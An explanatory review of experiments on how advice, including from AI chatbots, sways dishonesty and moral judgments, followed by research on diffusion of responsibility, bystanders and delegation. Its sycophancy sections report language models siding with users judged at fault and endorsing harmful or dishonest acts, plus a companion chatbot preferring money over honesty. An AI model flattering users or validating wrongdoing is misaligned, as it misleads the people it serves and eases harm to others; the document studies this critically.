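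No published study appears to have repeated either experiment with a current chatbot. The effect might be larger, because a chatbot can answer a person's doubts and fit its reasons to their situation. It might also disappear if the chatbot refused to recommend lying. GPT-J gave dishonest advice because the researchers had trained it on such advice, so the experiment doesn't show how often AI systems would give it unprompted.

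Leib and colleagues say that AI advice can cause wrongdoing only if a system gives bad advice and a person follows it, and that they studied only the second step. For the first step, they offer an anecdote about asking Replika, a companion chatbot, whether it preferred money or honesty. It answered "money."

People usually give too little weight to advice, especially advice they did not ask for, so it is notable that these texts had any effect. An employee who asks a chatbot a question may be more willing to listen to its answer.

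### Why disclosure didn't help

A common proposal for reducing the risks of AI is to tell people when they are dealing with it. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act required chatbots to identify themselves as AI. Leib and colleagues saw three ways people might respond to advice they know comes from AI. They might follow it less, because they distrust machines on moral questions or because a machine's advice is weak evidence of what other people find acceptable. They might follow it more, because a model trained on millions of pages could seem to reflect the views of more people than one human adviser does. Or they might not care whether the advice comes from an AI or a person.

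The results favour the last possibility. When people knew the source, those who read AI advice to lie reported 4.62 on average and those who read human advice to lie reported 4.59. Disclosing that the advice came from an AI system changed the average by only 0.02. The 95% interval for that change is −0.25 to 0.29, so the experiment could have missed a reduction of up to about 40% in the effect of the advice. In a separate comparison of statistical models, the data were at least ten times more likely under a model that used only the type of advice than under any model that also included the source or its disclosure.

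The extra groups provide no further support for disclosure. Among people whose AI advice came from a model trained on text by writers with the same incentives as their readers, the average report was 0.3 higher when the source was disclosed. One difference of this size could be due to chance, since there are so many groups to compare.

The experiment is a slightly odd test of disclosure, because people in the undisclosed groups knew there was an even chance that an AI system had written their advice. Someone who meets undisclosed AI text in ordinary life may assume that a person wrote it. Participants could not have worked out the source from the text. When Leib and colleagues paid them to guess, they were right 49.9% of the time, and they guessed "AI" for 57% of both the AI texts and the human texts. Comparing the groups who were told the source avoids the problem of the even chance, and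 between those groups, it made no difference whether the advice came from a person or an AI system.

This result makes sense if people use advice as a justification. "It's just a game" is as good or bad a reason from an algorithm as from a person, and labelling the source doesn't remove the reason or show that the advice is wrong. The writers in this experiment had to hide that they stood to gain, and Leib and colleagues suggest that people might react differently if they knew. Other warnings could therefore still work. For example, a notice that the company does not accept a chatbot's answer as approval would give the employee different information from a notice that the answer came from a chatbot.

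### Justification or shared responsibility

Advice could also lead people to lie through displacement of responsibility, in which they treat the adviser as the real author of the lie. We can compare this explanation with justification using participants' ratings after they reported their rolls. These are the average ratings, on scales from 0 to 100, from people who did not know the source of their advice.

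| How participants rated over-reporting | No advice | AI advice to be honest | AI advice to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifiable | 29 | 29 | 41 |
| Common | 66 | 63 | 75 |
| Appropriate | 25 | 22 | 34 |

Advice to lie made lying seem more justifiable, more common and more appropriate. It did not persuade most people, since a rating of 41 is below the midpoint of the scale. When people knew the source, human and AI advice had similar effects on all three ratings.

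Advice to lie had no comparable effect on responsibility. On the split responsibility scale, where higher scores mean more responsibility for the adviser, people who did not know the source averaged 26 after AI advice to lie and 24 after AI advice to be honest. Among people who knew the source, the average was 28 for AI advisers and 27 for human advisers. Participants therefore assigned about a quarter of the responsibility to the adviser in each case.

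The regression results are similar. Among people who got advice, those who rated lying as more justifiable or more common reported higher numbers. Ratings of appropriateness and shared responsibility did not predict the numbers people reported once the other ratings were included. If displacing responsibility onto the adviser were the main explanation, people who held the adviser more responsible should have lied more.

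This favours justification over displacement, but less strongly than it may seem, because participants gave their ratings after reporting their rolls. Someone may have lied first and decided afterwards that lying was justifiable. For this reason, Leib and colleagues decline to draw causal conclusions. Random assignment shows that the advice changed the ratings, but not whether it did so before or after the person decided to lie.

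The ratings also account for only part of the effect. Compared with AI advice to be honest, AI advice to lie raised reports by 0.59 when the regression left out the ratings and by 0.40 when it included all four. Even if the ratings captured real causes of the lying, about two thirds of the effect would remain unexplained. However, answers to single questions are imprecise and may understate how much people's beliefs mattered.

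The average responsibility rating also includes honest people, which could hide a shift among the liars. If two in five people lied after AI advice to lie, and each liar shifted 20 points of responsibility to the adviser, the group average would rise by only 8 points. That is within the 95% interval for the difference between advice to lie and advice to be honest (−4 to 9), so the experiment can't rule out that the liars blamed their advisers substantially.

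### Norms, persuasion and permission

Advice might work for reasons other than justification, even if displacement is not one of them. People could learn about social norms from it. Köbis and colleagues divide these into injunctive norms, about what people find acceptable, and descriptive norms, about what people actually do. They report that descriptive norms influence wrongdoing especially strongly. An employee who hears "claim it" may conclude that everyone in the office claims such dinners, and do the same without needing a justification.

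The ratings fit this explanation quite well, since advice to lie made lying seem more common, and people who thought it common reported higher numbers. But if people were simply learning about norms, advice to be honest should have made lying seem rarer and reduced it, and it did neither reliably. Participants may have dismissed this advice as something people feel obliged to write. Learning about norms is also hard to separate completely from finding a justification, because "everyone does it" is itself a familiar justification.

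The advice may also have persuaded people that lying would pay. Several of the GPT-J texts pointed out that nobody would see the participant's roll. This could reassure someone who was afraid of being caught, or suggest lying to someone who had not thought of it, without giving either of them a moral reason to lie. If advice also sways people who gain nothing by following it, as in experiments with trolley dilemmas, self-serving justification can't fully explain its influence.

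Participants may also have taken the advice as permission. The researchers ran and paid for the task and introduced each text with the words "To help you with your decision". A participant could reasonably think that researchers who passed on advice to lie would not much mind if someone lied. In the expense case, this would be like the finance department forwarding a chatbot's suggestion to claim the dinner. An employee who finds the same suggestion on their own has no sign that the company approves.

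A new experiment could distinguish between these explanations by telling some people only that nobody will see their roll, telling others only how often people over-report, and giving others a moral reason to lie. Researchers could also ask some participants, before they roll, how justifiable lying is. If the moral reason produced more lying than either kind of information, the case for the justification explanation would be much stronger.

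### Did the advice make people feel less guilty?

If advice works as a justification, people who are advised to lie might feel less guilty about lying. According to the press release from BlueSky Education, knowing that the advice came from AI might help people "feel less guilty about it". The news site TechRound went further and reported that this knowledge sometimes did make people feel less guilty.

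The figures in Leib and colleagues' appendix do not support the idea that advice to lie reduces guilt. On a scale from 0 to 100, guilt averaged 8.2 without advice and 11.2 after advice to lie, a rise just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). Guilt fell to 4.1 only after advice to be honest. They found no evidence that the effect of disclosure on guilt depended on the combination of source and type of advice (*p* = 0.919).

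These are group averages, so guilt could rise because more people lied, even if each liar felt less guilty than they would have without the advice. Over-reporting more than doubled after advice to lie, while guilt rose by only about a third, which is weak evidence for this explanation. But people who read honest advice lied about as much as those who read nothing and reported half the guilt, even though honest advice hardly justifies lying. To find out whether advice relieves guilt, researchers would need a task that shows who lied. Average guilt was also at most about 11 out of 100 in all three conditions, so there was little for the advice to relieve.

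## Why weak advice is enough and how people choose advisers

Many of the texts that encouraged lying in the die-rolling experiment gave reasons, but a colleague or a chatbot might just say "claim it". If people follow advice because its reasons convince them, a bare instruction should have little effect, and even less when it comes from a source with no moral authority.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested both predictions in an online experiment in May 2023. Participants read about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, which will kill the stranger. Before judging whether pushing is right, they read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. ChatGPT had written all the advice, but for half the participants the researchers cut the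 argument and left a single sentence of advice. They told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a "moral advisor".

The table shows the share of the 1,269 participants analysed who thought that pushing was right.

| Advice | ChatGPT, with argument | ChatGPT, no argument | "Moral advisor", with argument | "Moral advisor", no argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
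| To push | 70% | 77% | 75% | 78% |
| Not to push | 27% | 23% | 18% | 19% |

With ChatGPT as the adviser, the gap between the two kinds of advice was 43 percentage points with an argument and 54 without one. Averaged over both advisers, the gap was 6.5 points smaller when the advice included an argument. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a 95% interval from 16 points smaller to 3 points larger, so the arguments can't have widened the gap much. These arguments were only a few sentences long, and better ones might have had more effect.

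On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible with an argument (3.95) than without one (3.29), but they were no more likely to follow it. They also gave ChatGPT less moral authority than the "moral advisor" (2.28 against 2.91), although the two had much the same influence. Even the moral advisor scored below the midpoint, which is unsurprising for an anonymous adviser. The experiment shows that advisers can influence people without having much authority, but not how much more influence a real authority, such as the manager who approves expenses, would have.

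### A cheap way out of a dilemma

Krügel and colleagues think that people follow advice because it spares them an unpleasant choice between two bad options. Any recommendation makes the choice easier, and people then persuade themselves that they had a good reason to follow it. As evidence, the researchers point to ratings from participants who followed the advice. Those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it as more plausible than those who read the same words from a "moral advisor" (4.31 against 3.79 when the advice included an argument), but they rated its source as less authoritative. Krügel and colleagues infer that people who couldn't appeal to the adviser's authority compensated by thinking better of the advice. A simpler possibility is that participants expected little of a chatbot in 2023 and were impressed that it wrote sensibly.

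This escape differs from a self-serving justification, because nobody in the experiment gained anything from pushing the stranger. The employee with the £60 dinner has no such dilemma. They know which answer they want, and advice is useful to them mainly if it gives that answer. In the die-rolling experiment, only advice to lie had a clear effect. The trolley results may be one-sided too, but we can't tell, because every participant read advice. Most people in other studies say pushing is wrong, so advice to push may account for most of the gap.

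Anchoring could also explain the results. An anchor is an answer that people see before forming their own and that pulls theirs towards it, even without an argument or an authoritative source. The experiment grew out of one that Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl ran in December 2022 and reported in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023). In that earlier study, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, even though judgments differed sharply depending on which advice people had read. Someone who uses an adviser to escape a hard decision might be expected to give the adviser some credit, so the participants' denial fits better with an influence they didn't notice.

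An experiment could separate the explanations by giving people advice on both an easy moral question and a hard one. If advice works by relieving distress, it should have much less effect when the decision causes none. But anchoring might weaken too, since people are surer of their answers to easy questions, so the experiment would also need to measure how distressing each decision was.

The evidence of real persuasion is better when people discuss a moral question at length. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with a version of the language model GPT-4o that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. Each group moved towards its chatbot's principles. Most of this shift remained two weeks later, when participants judged the dilemmas again alone. Relief at avoiding a hard choice would probably not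 last that long. Some participants may have remembered their earlier answers, but a second experiment found that such conversations also changed how people evaluated public policies. These participants exchanged about 49 messages each with the chatbot, though, so the result doesn't explain why a single sentence was enough in the trolley experiment.

Both trolley experiments may also exaggerate the influence of advice, because the researchers kept only participants who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. In the 2023 study, 767 of 1,851 people (41%) passed these checks. Someone who was advised against pushing but decided it was right may misremember the advice as recommending it, and so be excluded.

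Suppose advice has no effect and 40% of people approve of pushing regardless of which advice they read. If 90% of those who agree with the advice pass the check, but only 50% of those who disagree do, approval among the people who remain will be 55% after advice to push and 27% after advice not to. Different pass rates could produce the gaps in the table on their own only if people who agreed with the advice were roughly two and a half to four times as likely to pass as those who disagreed. A difference that large is probably unrealistic, so pass rates probably don't explain the whole result, but the true effect could be much smaller than the table suggests.

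### Advisers who can take the blame

Even if a bare sentence from a chatbot is enough, the choice of adviser can still matter, because someone who expects to answer for a decision later has a reason to prefer an adviser whom others will blame. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch studied this in *Managerial advice-taking* (2023) with 143 managers from German-speaking countries, who had to decide how many walking aids a company should produce. The managers received a sales forecast from an adviser described as either a human marketing expert or an AI system, and they could change it. The researchers deliberately made the forecast poor, and the managers had a reason to correct it because they earned a small bonus that depended on profit.

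Managers whose final figure missed actual sales by more than 10% had to write a justification of at least 200 characters. In one condition, they were exempt if they left the adviser's forecast unchanged, however wrong it proved to be, so they lost the exemption if they tried to improve the forecast. Aschauer and colleagues call the adviser "blamable" in this condition.

Managers changed a human expert's forecast by 5.05% on average when they could not blame the expert and by 2.76% when they could. They changed an AI system's forecast by 5.18% and 5.99%, respectively. Aschauer and colleagues conclude that managers prefer to share responsibility with a human, perhaps because they expect their superiors to more readily accept a human as the culprit. When managers could blame the AI system, those who felt comfortable interacting with it changed its forecast by 4.48%, compared with 6.85% for those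 who felt less comfortable. The researchers treat this comfort as a sign that managers saw the system as socially competent, and therefore as a better scapegoat.

The evidence for these preferences is weak. The managers never chose between advisers, so their preference is inferred from how much of a forecast they left unchanged. Of the 225 managers recruited, 82 failed the comprehension questions, which left 23 in the group with a blamable human expert. The difference between human and AI advisers falls just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.059), as does the role of social competence (*p* = 0.071). Managers also felt less responsible with a blamable adviser of either kind, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an AI system can't take the blame.

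*Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes another study in which managers felt differently about their responsibility with an AI partner than with a human one only when the scenario involved breaking an ethical norm. A sales forecasting task may therefore not reveal this difference because, unlike a false expense claim, an inaccurate forecast breaks no such norm.

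In *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* (2023), 806 participants chose between a human and an algorithmic adviser for a medical or financial decision. They saw human advisers as more responsible than algorithms, and this perception affected whether they preferred the human, even after accounting for the adviser's competence. Making it harder to pass responsibility to the adviser changed how responsible participants rated the human, but not the algorithm. This supports the idea that people value human advisers partly because they can share responsibility with them. However, participants also rated the advisers' responsibility, which may have prompted them to think about it when choosing.

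An employee who expects the finance department to question a claim may therefore do better to ask a colleague. If they only want to feel all right about the claim, a chatbot could be enough, and nobody else needs to know they asked. In some experiments, people act more selfishly when advisers are available, and easy access to a chatbot could have the same effect even if the chatbot makes a poor scapegoat.

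### Chatbots that take the user's side

A chatbot is also more useful as cover if it tends to agree with the person asking. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for excessive agreement, flattery or validation. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

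Cheng and colleagues also gave the models 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a piece of work. Among replies that clearly approved or disapproved, an average of 47% approved. A typical model gave only about 1,430 such replies, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of all the statements. The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do, appears to be a difference in percentage points, because no relative increase can be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was 0%.

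Cheng and colleagues then tested the effects of such agreement in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

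| Experiment | Effect of agreement on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people knew more about them and had already made up their minds. Participants mostly reported intentions, but some also wrote a message to the other person. In these messages, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. People trusted the source of a reply more when they thought it was a human rather than an AI system, but this belief made no detectable difference to how they judged themselves.

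Agreement seems to work as a justification here rather than an excuse, since people came to think they had acted rightly. It came after the act, so it could not have caused the original behaviour. It might still make people more likely to do it again, or stop an employee from paying back the £60.

These experiments compare getting agreeable replies with getting critical ones, rather than with getting no advice. If the critical replies made people more contrite, the agreeable ones may have had little effect. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because people often took neutral replies as approval.

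*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included people who got no advice. The study gave each of 1,510 Americans ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning, or went straight to the decision. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Even so, it brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between them. The more sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect on the gap. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 experts, most of whom had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people further apart.

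The likely reason is that even a flattering chatbot mentions some facts and objections that people had not considered. Convergence was no weaker in moral decisions than in others. This is good evidence that agreeable chatbots don't usually push people further in the direction they already favour. It is less reassuring about rule-breaking, because few of the tasks let anyone do something plainly wrong. Convergence can also make some people behave worse, since a person who leans towards generosity may end up giving less.

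Sycophancy also varies between a model's consumer app and its developer interface. In Klem and Peters (2026), *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, newer models judged 1,000 quarrels, each described once from each side. DeepSeek's model told both sides they were not at fault in 43% of quarrels through its consumer app and in 82.3% through its developer interface. On most other measures, however, consumer apps were more sycophantic, so tests that use only developer interfaces may underestimate how much agreement ordinary users get.

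### Asking until the wanted answer comes

Participants in the trolley and die-rolling experiments did not ask for the advice they received. The researchers assigned it at random, so it could not depend on what each person wanted to hear. The employee, however, can choose when to ask, how to describe the dinner and when to stop. If they stop only when the answer is yes, the advice they end up with depends more on their persistence than on the merits of the claim.

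A chatbot makes this easy because it can give different answers to the same question. While preparing their 2023 experiment, Krügel and colleagues asked ChatGPT essentially the same question in several new conversations, and it recommended both for and against sacrificing one person to save five. Suppose a chatbot approves a doubtful expense claim in one out of five new conversations, whatever the facts. An employee who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one yes (1 − 0.8⁵). That yes is no evidence that the claim is acceptable, but it may still feel like permission.

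People can also argue with an answer they dislike. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automated classifier to examine about 38,000 conversations in which people asked the company's chatbot what to do in their personal lives. It found sycophancy in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they did not. In conversations about relationships, the overall rate was 25%, and users pushed back more often than average. Pushback may have caused some of this sycophancy, but the comparison can't prove it, because users may push back most in one-sided disputes, where a chatbot would have trouble staying neutral anyway. In tests on difficult conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor.

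Such conversations don't reveal whether people wanted an excuse or honestly thought the chatbot had misunderstood them. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for a related pattern by asking participants, before each decision, whether they would rather talk to a chatbot about it or save the conversation for a later decision. Participants were no more eager to talk about decisions where the chatbot did less to move them away from what they already favored. This is weak evidence against the idea that people generally seek approval, although people with something to hide might behave differently.

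It is also unclear how much agreement people want. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the agreeable chatbot more than the critical one and were about 13% more willing to use it again. But those in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one. Both results make sense if people dislike criticism but see little value in a chatbot that only repeats their own view. People's opinion of advice may also change after they act on it. Anthropic analyzed conversations that might weaken people's control over their own decisions and found that users tended to rate them well at the time, but poorly once they appeared to have acted on them. The poor ratings could reflect regret at following the advice, or just disappointment with the outcome.

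## How responsibility is shared among people

An employee can blame the adviser whose advice they followed, the other people they acted with, or the assistant they gave the job to. People often call all three "diffusion of responsibility", although the evidence on each is quite different.

Suppose four colleagues, none of them in charge, went to the £60 dinner and all signed the claim. Responsibility is diffused among them, because each can think that the other three would have claimed anyway, or that any of them could have objected.

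Now suppose only the employee went, and the manager said "claim it". The employee fills in the form but sees the manager as the one responsible for the claim, which is called displacement of responsibility. It is easiest to displace responsibility onto someone who can give orders, though people might also displace it onto a colleague or a chatbot.

In delegation, the employee gives the receipt to an assistant, says "deal with this", and leaves the assistant to decide whether to call the friend a client. Delegation describes who does what, so it need not change how responsible anyone feels. But it can lead both people to displace responsibility, if the employee thinks the assistant chose to lie and the assistant thinks the employee wanted the lie.

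Diffusion and displacement are both part of the psychologist Albert Bandura's account of moral disengagement. Bandura argues that people usually avoid doing wrong partly because they would condemn themselves for it. Moral disengagement is how they avoid this self-condemnation while keeping their moral standards. His list of ways to do this also includes moral justification, which resembles the self-serving justifications discussed earlier. Delegation is not on the list, but it makes displacement easier.

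The best-known evidence on displacement of responsibility comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s, in which many people gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to continue. But people can obey and still feel responsible, and most advisers have far less authority than an experimenter in the room. In the die-rolling experiment by Leib and colleagues, participants assigned the adviser only about a quarter of the responsibility.

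### Bystanders

Research on diffusion of responsibility began with studies of people who failed to help. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put New York University students alone in small rooms to discuss their personal problems over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, including one of a man who said he was prone to seizures. During his second turn, he began to stammer, asked for help and choked, and after 125 seconds his microphone switched off. Only one microphone worked at a time, so participants couldn't find out what anyone else was doing.

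| Other bystanders the participant believed were listening | Participants | Went for help before the victim was cut off | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Everyone who thought they were the only bystander eventually went for help, but only 62% of those who thought there were four others did so within the six minutes allowed.

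Those who stayed in their rooms did not seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the man was all right. Participants who believed others were listening said this had not affected what they did, but the table shows that it had.

Darley and Latané give three reasons why a bystander in a group might not help: the duty to help seems shared, any blame for not helping seems shared, or someone else may already be helping. Only the first two make the bystander feel less responsible. A bystander who assumes that help is on its way might feel fully responsible and still see no point in going for help. Their experiment doesn't show which reason applied, because participants could not check what the others were doing.

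More bystanders did not necessarily make the victim less likely to get help. If each of *n* bystanders independently helps with probability *P*, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. Using the shares in the table, the chance that someone goes for help before the victim is cut off is about 85% with one bystander, 85% with two and 84% with five. But bystanders responded more slowly when they thought there were more of them. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone bystanders had responded, while none of those who thought there were four others had.

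These groups were very small. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 effects from more than 7,700 participants and found that people were less likely to help when others were present (*g* = −0.35). This effect is much smaller than the drop from 85% to 31% in the seizure experiment. The effect was weaker still when the situation was dangerous, when an attacker was present, or when the bystanders knew each other.

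In a 2005 experiment reported in The Psychologist, 50% of participants who were alone went to help a woman when a slight man became violent towards her, compared with 6% of those who had someone with them. When the man was large, the figures were 44% and 40%. Danger may make it obvious that someone needs help, and a second person is also more useful against a large attacker. Neither applies when several people in an office notice a doubtful expense claim, so each may well leave it to the others to speak up.

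### Who could have changed the outcome

Feeling less responsible is different from having made less difference to the outcome. Pivotality is how much the outcome depended on one person's act. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a way to measure it. Let *k* be the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that person's act. The person's degree of responsibility is then 1/(1 + *k*), or zero if the act was not a cause of the outcome.

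Suppose a committee of eleven approves the dinner by majority vote. If the vote is 6–5, any of the six could have reversed the decision alone, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1. If the vote is 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote could change the outcome, so each scores 1/6. If the vote is 8–3, each of the eight scores 1/3. Anyone who votes against the claim scores 0.

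The total of these scores can vary from case to case, whereas a split responsibility scale divides up a fixed amount. The six people who won the 6–5 vote have a total score of 6, while the eleven in the unanimous vote have a total of less than 2.

The formula also applies to advice. An employee might make the claim only because a colleague said to. The company would then have kept its £60 if either of them had acted differently, so both score 1. If two colleagues gave the same advice and one would have been enough, each colleague scores 1/2, but the employee still scores 1. Extra advisers can therefore reduce each adviser's responsibility without reducing the employee's.

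The formula gives a similar result for bystanders. If five people hear a seizure and none of them helps, each scores 1, because any of them could have fetched help alone. If diffusion of responsibility explains the results of the seizure experiment, people felt less responsible even though the formula does not lower their score.

The formula leaves out what people knew, which matters a great deal for blame. Chockler and Halpern give the example of ten marksmen who shoot a prisoner. One has live bullets, the others have blanks, and nobody knows who has which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. To account for what the marksmen knew, Chockler and Halpern define a "degree of blame", the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear given what they knew. Each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10.

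Neither number measures moral blame in the ordinary sense, since both are defined without considering people's intentions or the alternatives they had. Chockler (2016) writes in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the degree of responsibility captures, at a qualitative level, how people allocate responsibility. That may be true of votes, but in some of the experiments on groups and intermediaries, people allocate responsibility differently.

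### Harm caused by groups

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020) studies groups that cause a harm themselves, unlike bystanders, who fail to prevent a harm that someone or something else causes. Participants in Bonn could take €10 and have a healthy mouse gassed, or take nothing and save it. The mice were left over from laboratory breeding, and laboratories would normally have killed them all, but participants learned this only afterwards. Some participants decided alone about one mouse. Others decided in groups of eight about eight mice, all of which died if even one person took the money.

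In Falk and Szech's 2017 working paper, 46.0% of the 124 people who decided alone chose to kill, compared with 58.6% of the 128 people in groups. Every group lost all its mice, mostly because the mice survived only if all eight members refused to kill. Even if people in groups had been no more willing to kill than people alone, a group would have saved its mice only 0.7% of the time (0.54⁸).

Falk and Szech explain the change in behaviour with a simple model. A person takes the money if they value it at more than *p* × *c*, where *c* is the moral cost of the deaths and *p* is the chance that their own choice decides the outcome. For someone who decides alone, *p* is 1. For someone who finds eight deaths three times as bad as one, being in a group makes killing more attractive whenever *p* is below one third. Half of the people in groups put *p* at 10% or less. Of the 17 who guessed that nobody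 else in their group would choose to kill, only one chose to kill.

People might have adjusted their guesses to justify what they had done. To check this, the researchers ran a second experiment and asked 87 outsiders to predict its results. Participants could keep €10 or have €15 go to a children's cancer charity. The outsiders' beliefs were very similar to the participants'. Being in a group had much the same effect as before. When alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% in groups, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole group's donation. When participants repeated the decision after learning that their group's donation was lost, the share who kept the money in groups rose by another 12.5 percentage points.

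This is good evidence that people behave worse when they expect to make no difference, but it doesn't show that they feel less responsible for the difference they make. Someone who thinks the mice will die anyway may see no reason to give up €10. About 18% of those who put their chance of being decisive at zero still refused the money, perhaps because they thought it wrong to take part whatever the result.

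*Guilt in Voting and Public Good Games*, by Rothenhäusler, Schweizer and Szech (2017), separates these ideas in a mathematical model. A group does something wrong if a required number of members vote for it, and everyone then receives the same benefit. If *Y* people vote in favour and the act goes ahead, each of them feels guilt equal to *x*(α + β/*Y*), plus γ*x* if their vote was decisive. Here *x* is how much the person cares about morality, α is guilt that stays the same however many people vote in favour, β is guilt that is divided among the supporters, and γ is the extra guilt from casting a decisive vote.

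One model predicts that people will be more willing to vote for wrongdoing when it needs more votes to pass. Shared guilt can contribute to this effect but isn't necessary for it. When one vote is enough, a person who wants the benefit can vote no, keep a clear conscience and hope that someone else votes yes. They can't do this when the vote must be unanimous, because their own no vote would block the wrongdoing.

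Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2020) tested the prediction in *Moral Transgressions by Groups*. Online participants in groups of three voted on whether to split $1.50 that would otherwise go to a charity for seriously ill children. The share who voted to take it was 67% when one vote was enough, 73% when two were needed and 79% when all three were.

The researchers then asked some participants how they would vote if their vote were decisive, to rule out the possibility that people were hoping others would vote to take the charity's money for them. The share willing to take the money rose more steeply across the three rules, from 49% to 63% to 78%. A decisive voter scores 1 under all three rules by Chockler and Halpern's formula, but people were much more willing to take the money when others had voted for it too.

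In another version, the other two members still voted, but random votes replaced theirs in deciding the outcome, so decisive voters had nobody to share the guilt with. Under the unanimity rule, 67% of decisive voters took the money, compared with 78% in an otherwise identical version where the other members' votes counted, which suggests that sharing guilt matters. But support for taking the money still rose from 50% to 67% as more votes were required, because decisive voters also went along with what the other two wanted, even though those votes had no effect. Some of what looks like diffusion of responsibility may therefore be reluctance to disappoint the group. The stakes were also tiny, at 50 cents each.

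### Punishing people who use intermediaries

These experiments show what people do in groups, but not whether observers excuse them. Observers seem to care whether a person's vote decided the outcome. Feess and colleagues cite an experiment in which people punished decisive voters more severely than other voters for an unfair outcome. Economists have also used costly punishment to study delegation.

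In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, worth 3 Swiss francs each. Player A could choose a fair division (5 points each) or an unfair one (9 each for A and B, 1 each for the other two), or leave the choice to B. One of the other two players could then spend a point to take away up to seven points in total from the rest of the group. In a separate version, A could leave the choice to a die with a 40% chance of picking the unfair division.

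| How the unfair division came about | Average points taken from A | Average points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated and B chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A delegated and the die picked it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

A avoided more than two thirds of the punishment by leaving the choice to B. Using the die reduced the punishment less, but A still lost fewer points than by choosing the unfair division directly, when A lost 4.64 points in that version. Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, however, A's score is the same whether A delegates to a B who is unfair or is unfair directly. When A delegates and B is unfair, both score 1 because either could have secured the fair division alone.

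Players seem to have expected this leniency. Only 17% of A players delegated when nobody could punish, compared with 56% when punishment was possible. Delegating also had the highest expected payoff, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair division and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. Other participants, who played the game ten times, delegated more often as they gained experience, and those they had treated unfairly did not become harsher towards delegators.

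One weakness of this design is that the punisher could take at most seven points in total, so punishing B more could mean punishing A less, as on a split responsibility scale. *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011) avoids this problem because observers could punish only the person who started the chain. That person could share $10 with a poorer player or keep it. They could also take the money from an intermediary, who then had less to pass on, or nothing. Observers punished people less for keeping money through an intermediary than for keeping it directly, even when the intermediary was completely passive and the poorer player ended up with less.

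People may be able to shift blame even to an intermediary who has no power to choose a fair outcome. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, Oexl and Grossman (2013) let a player delegate to someone who could choose only between two unfair divisions. The delegating player still escaped some punishment, and observers punished the intermediary more than when the first player chose directly. This extra punishment disappeared when the intermediary could only start a random draw. Observers seem to punish the last person who made a choice, even when all of that person's options were unfair.

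Delegation can also make the outcome worse. In three experiments reported in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases almost nothing. As Bartling and Fischbacher summarise the explanation, the person who hires feels less responsible and the agent feels they are just carrying out orders. The employee who tells an assistant to "deal with this" may benefit in the same way, without having to ask for a false claim.

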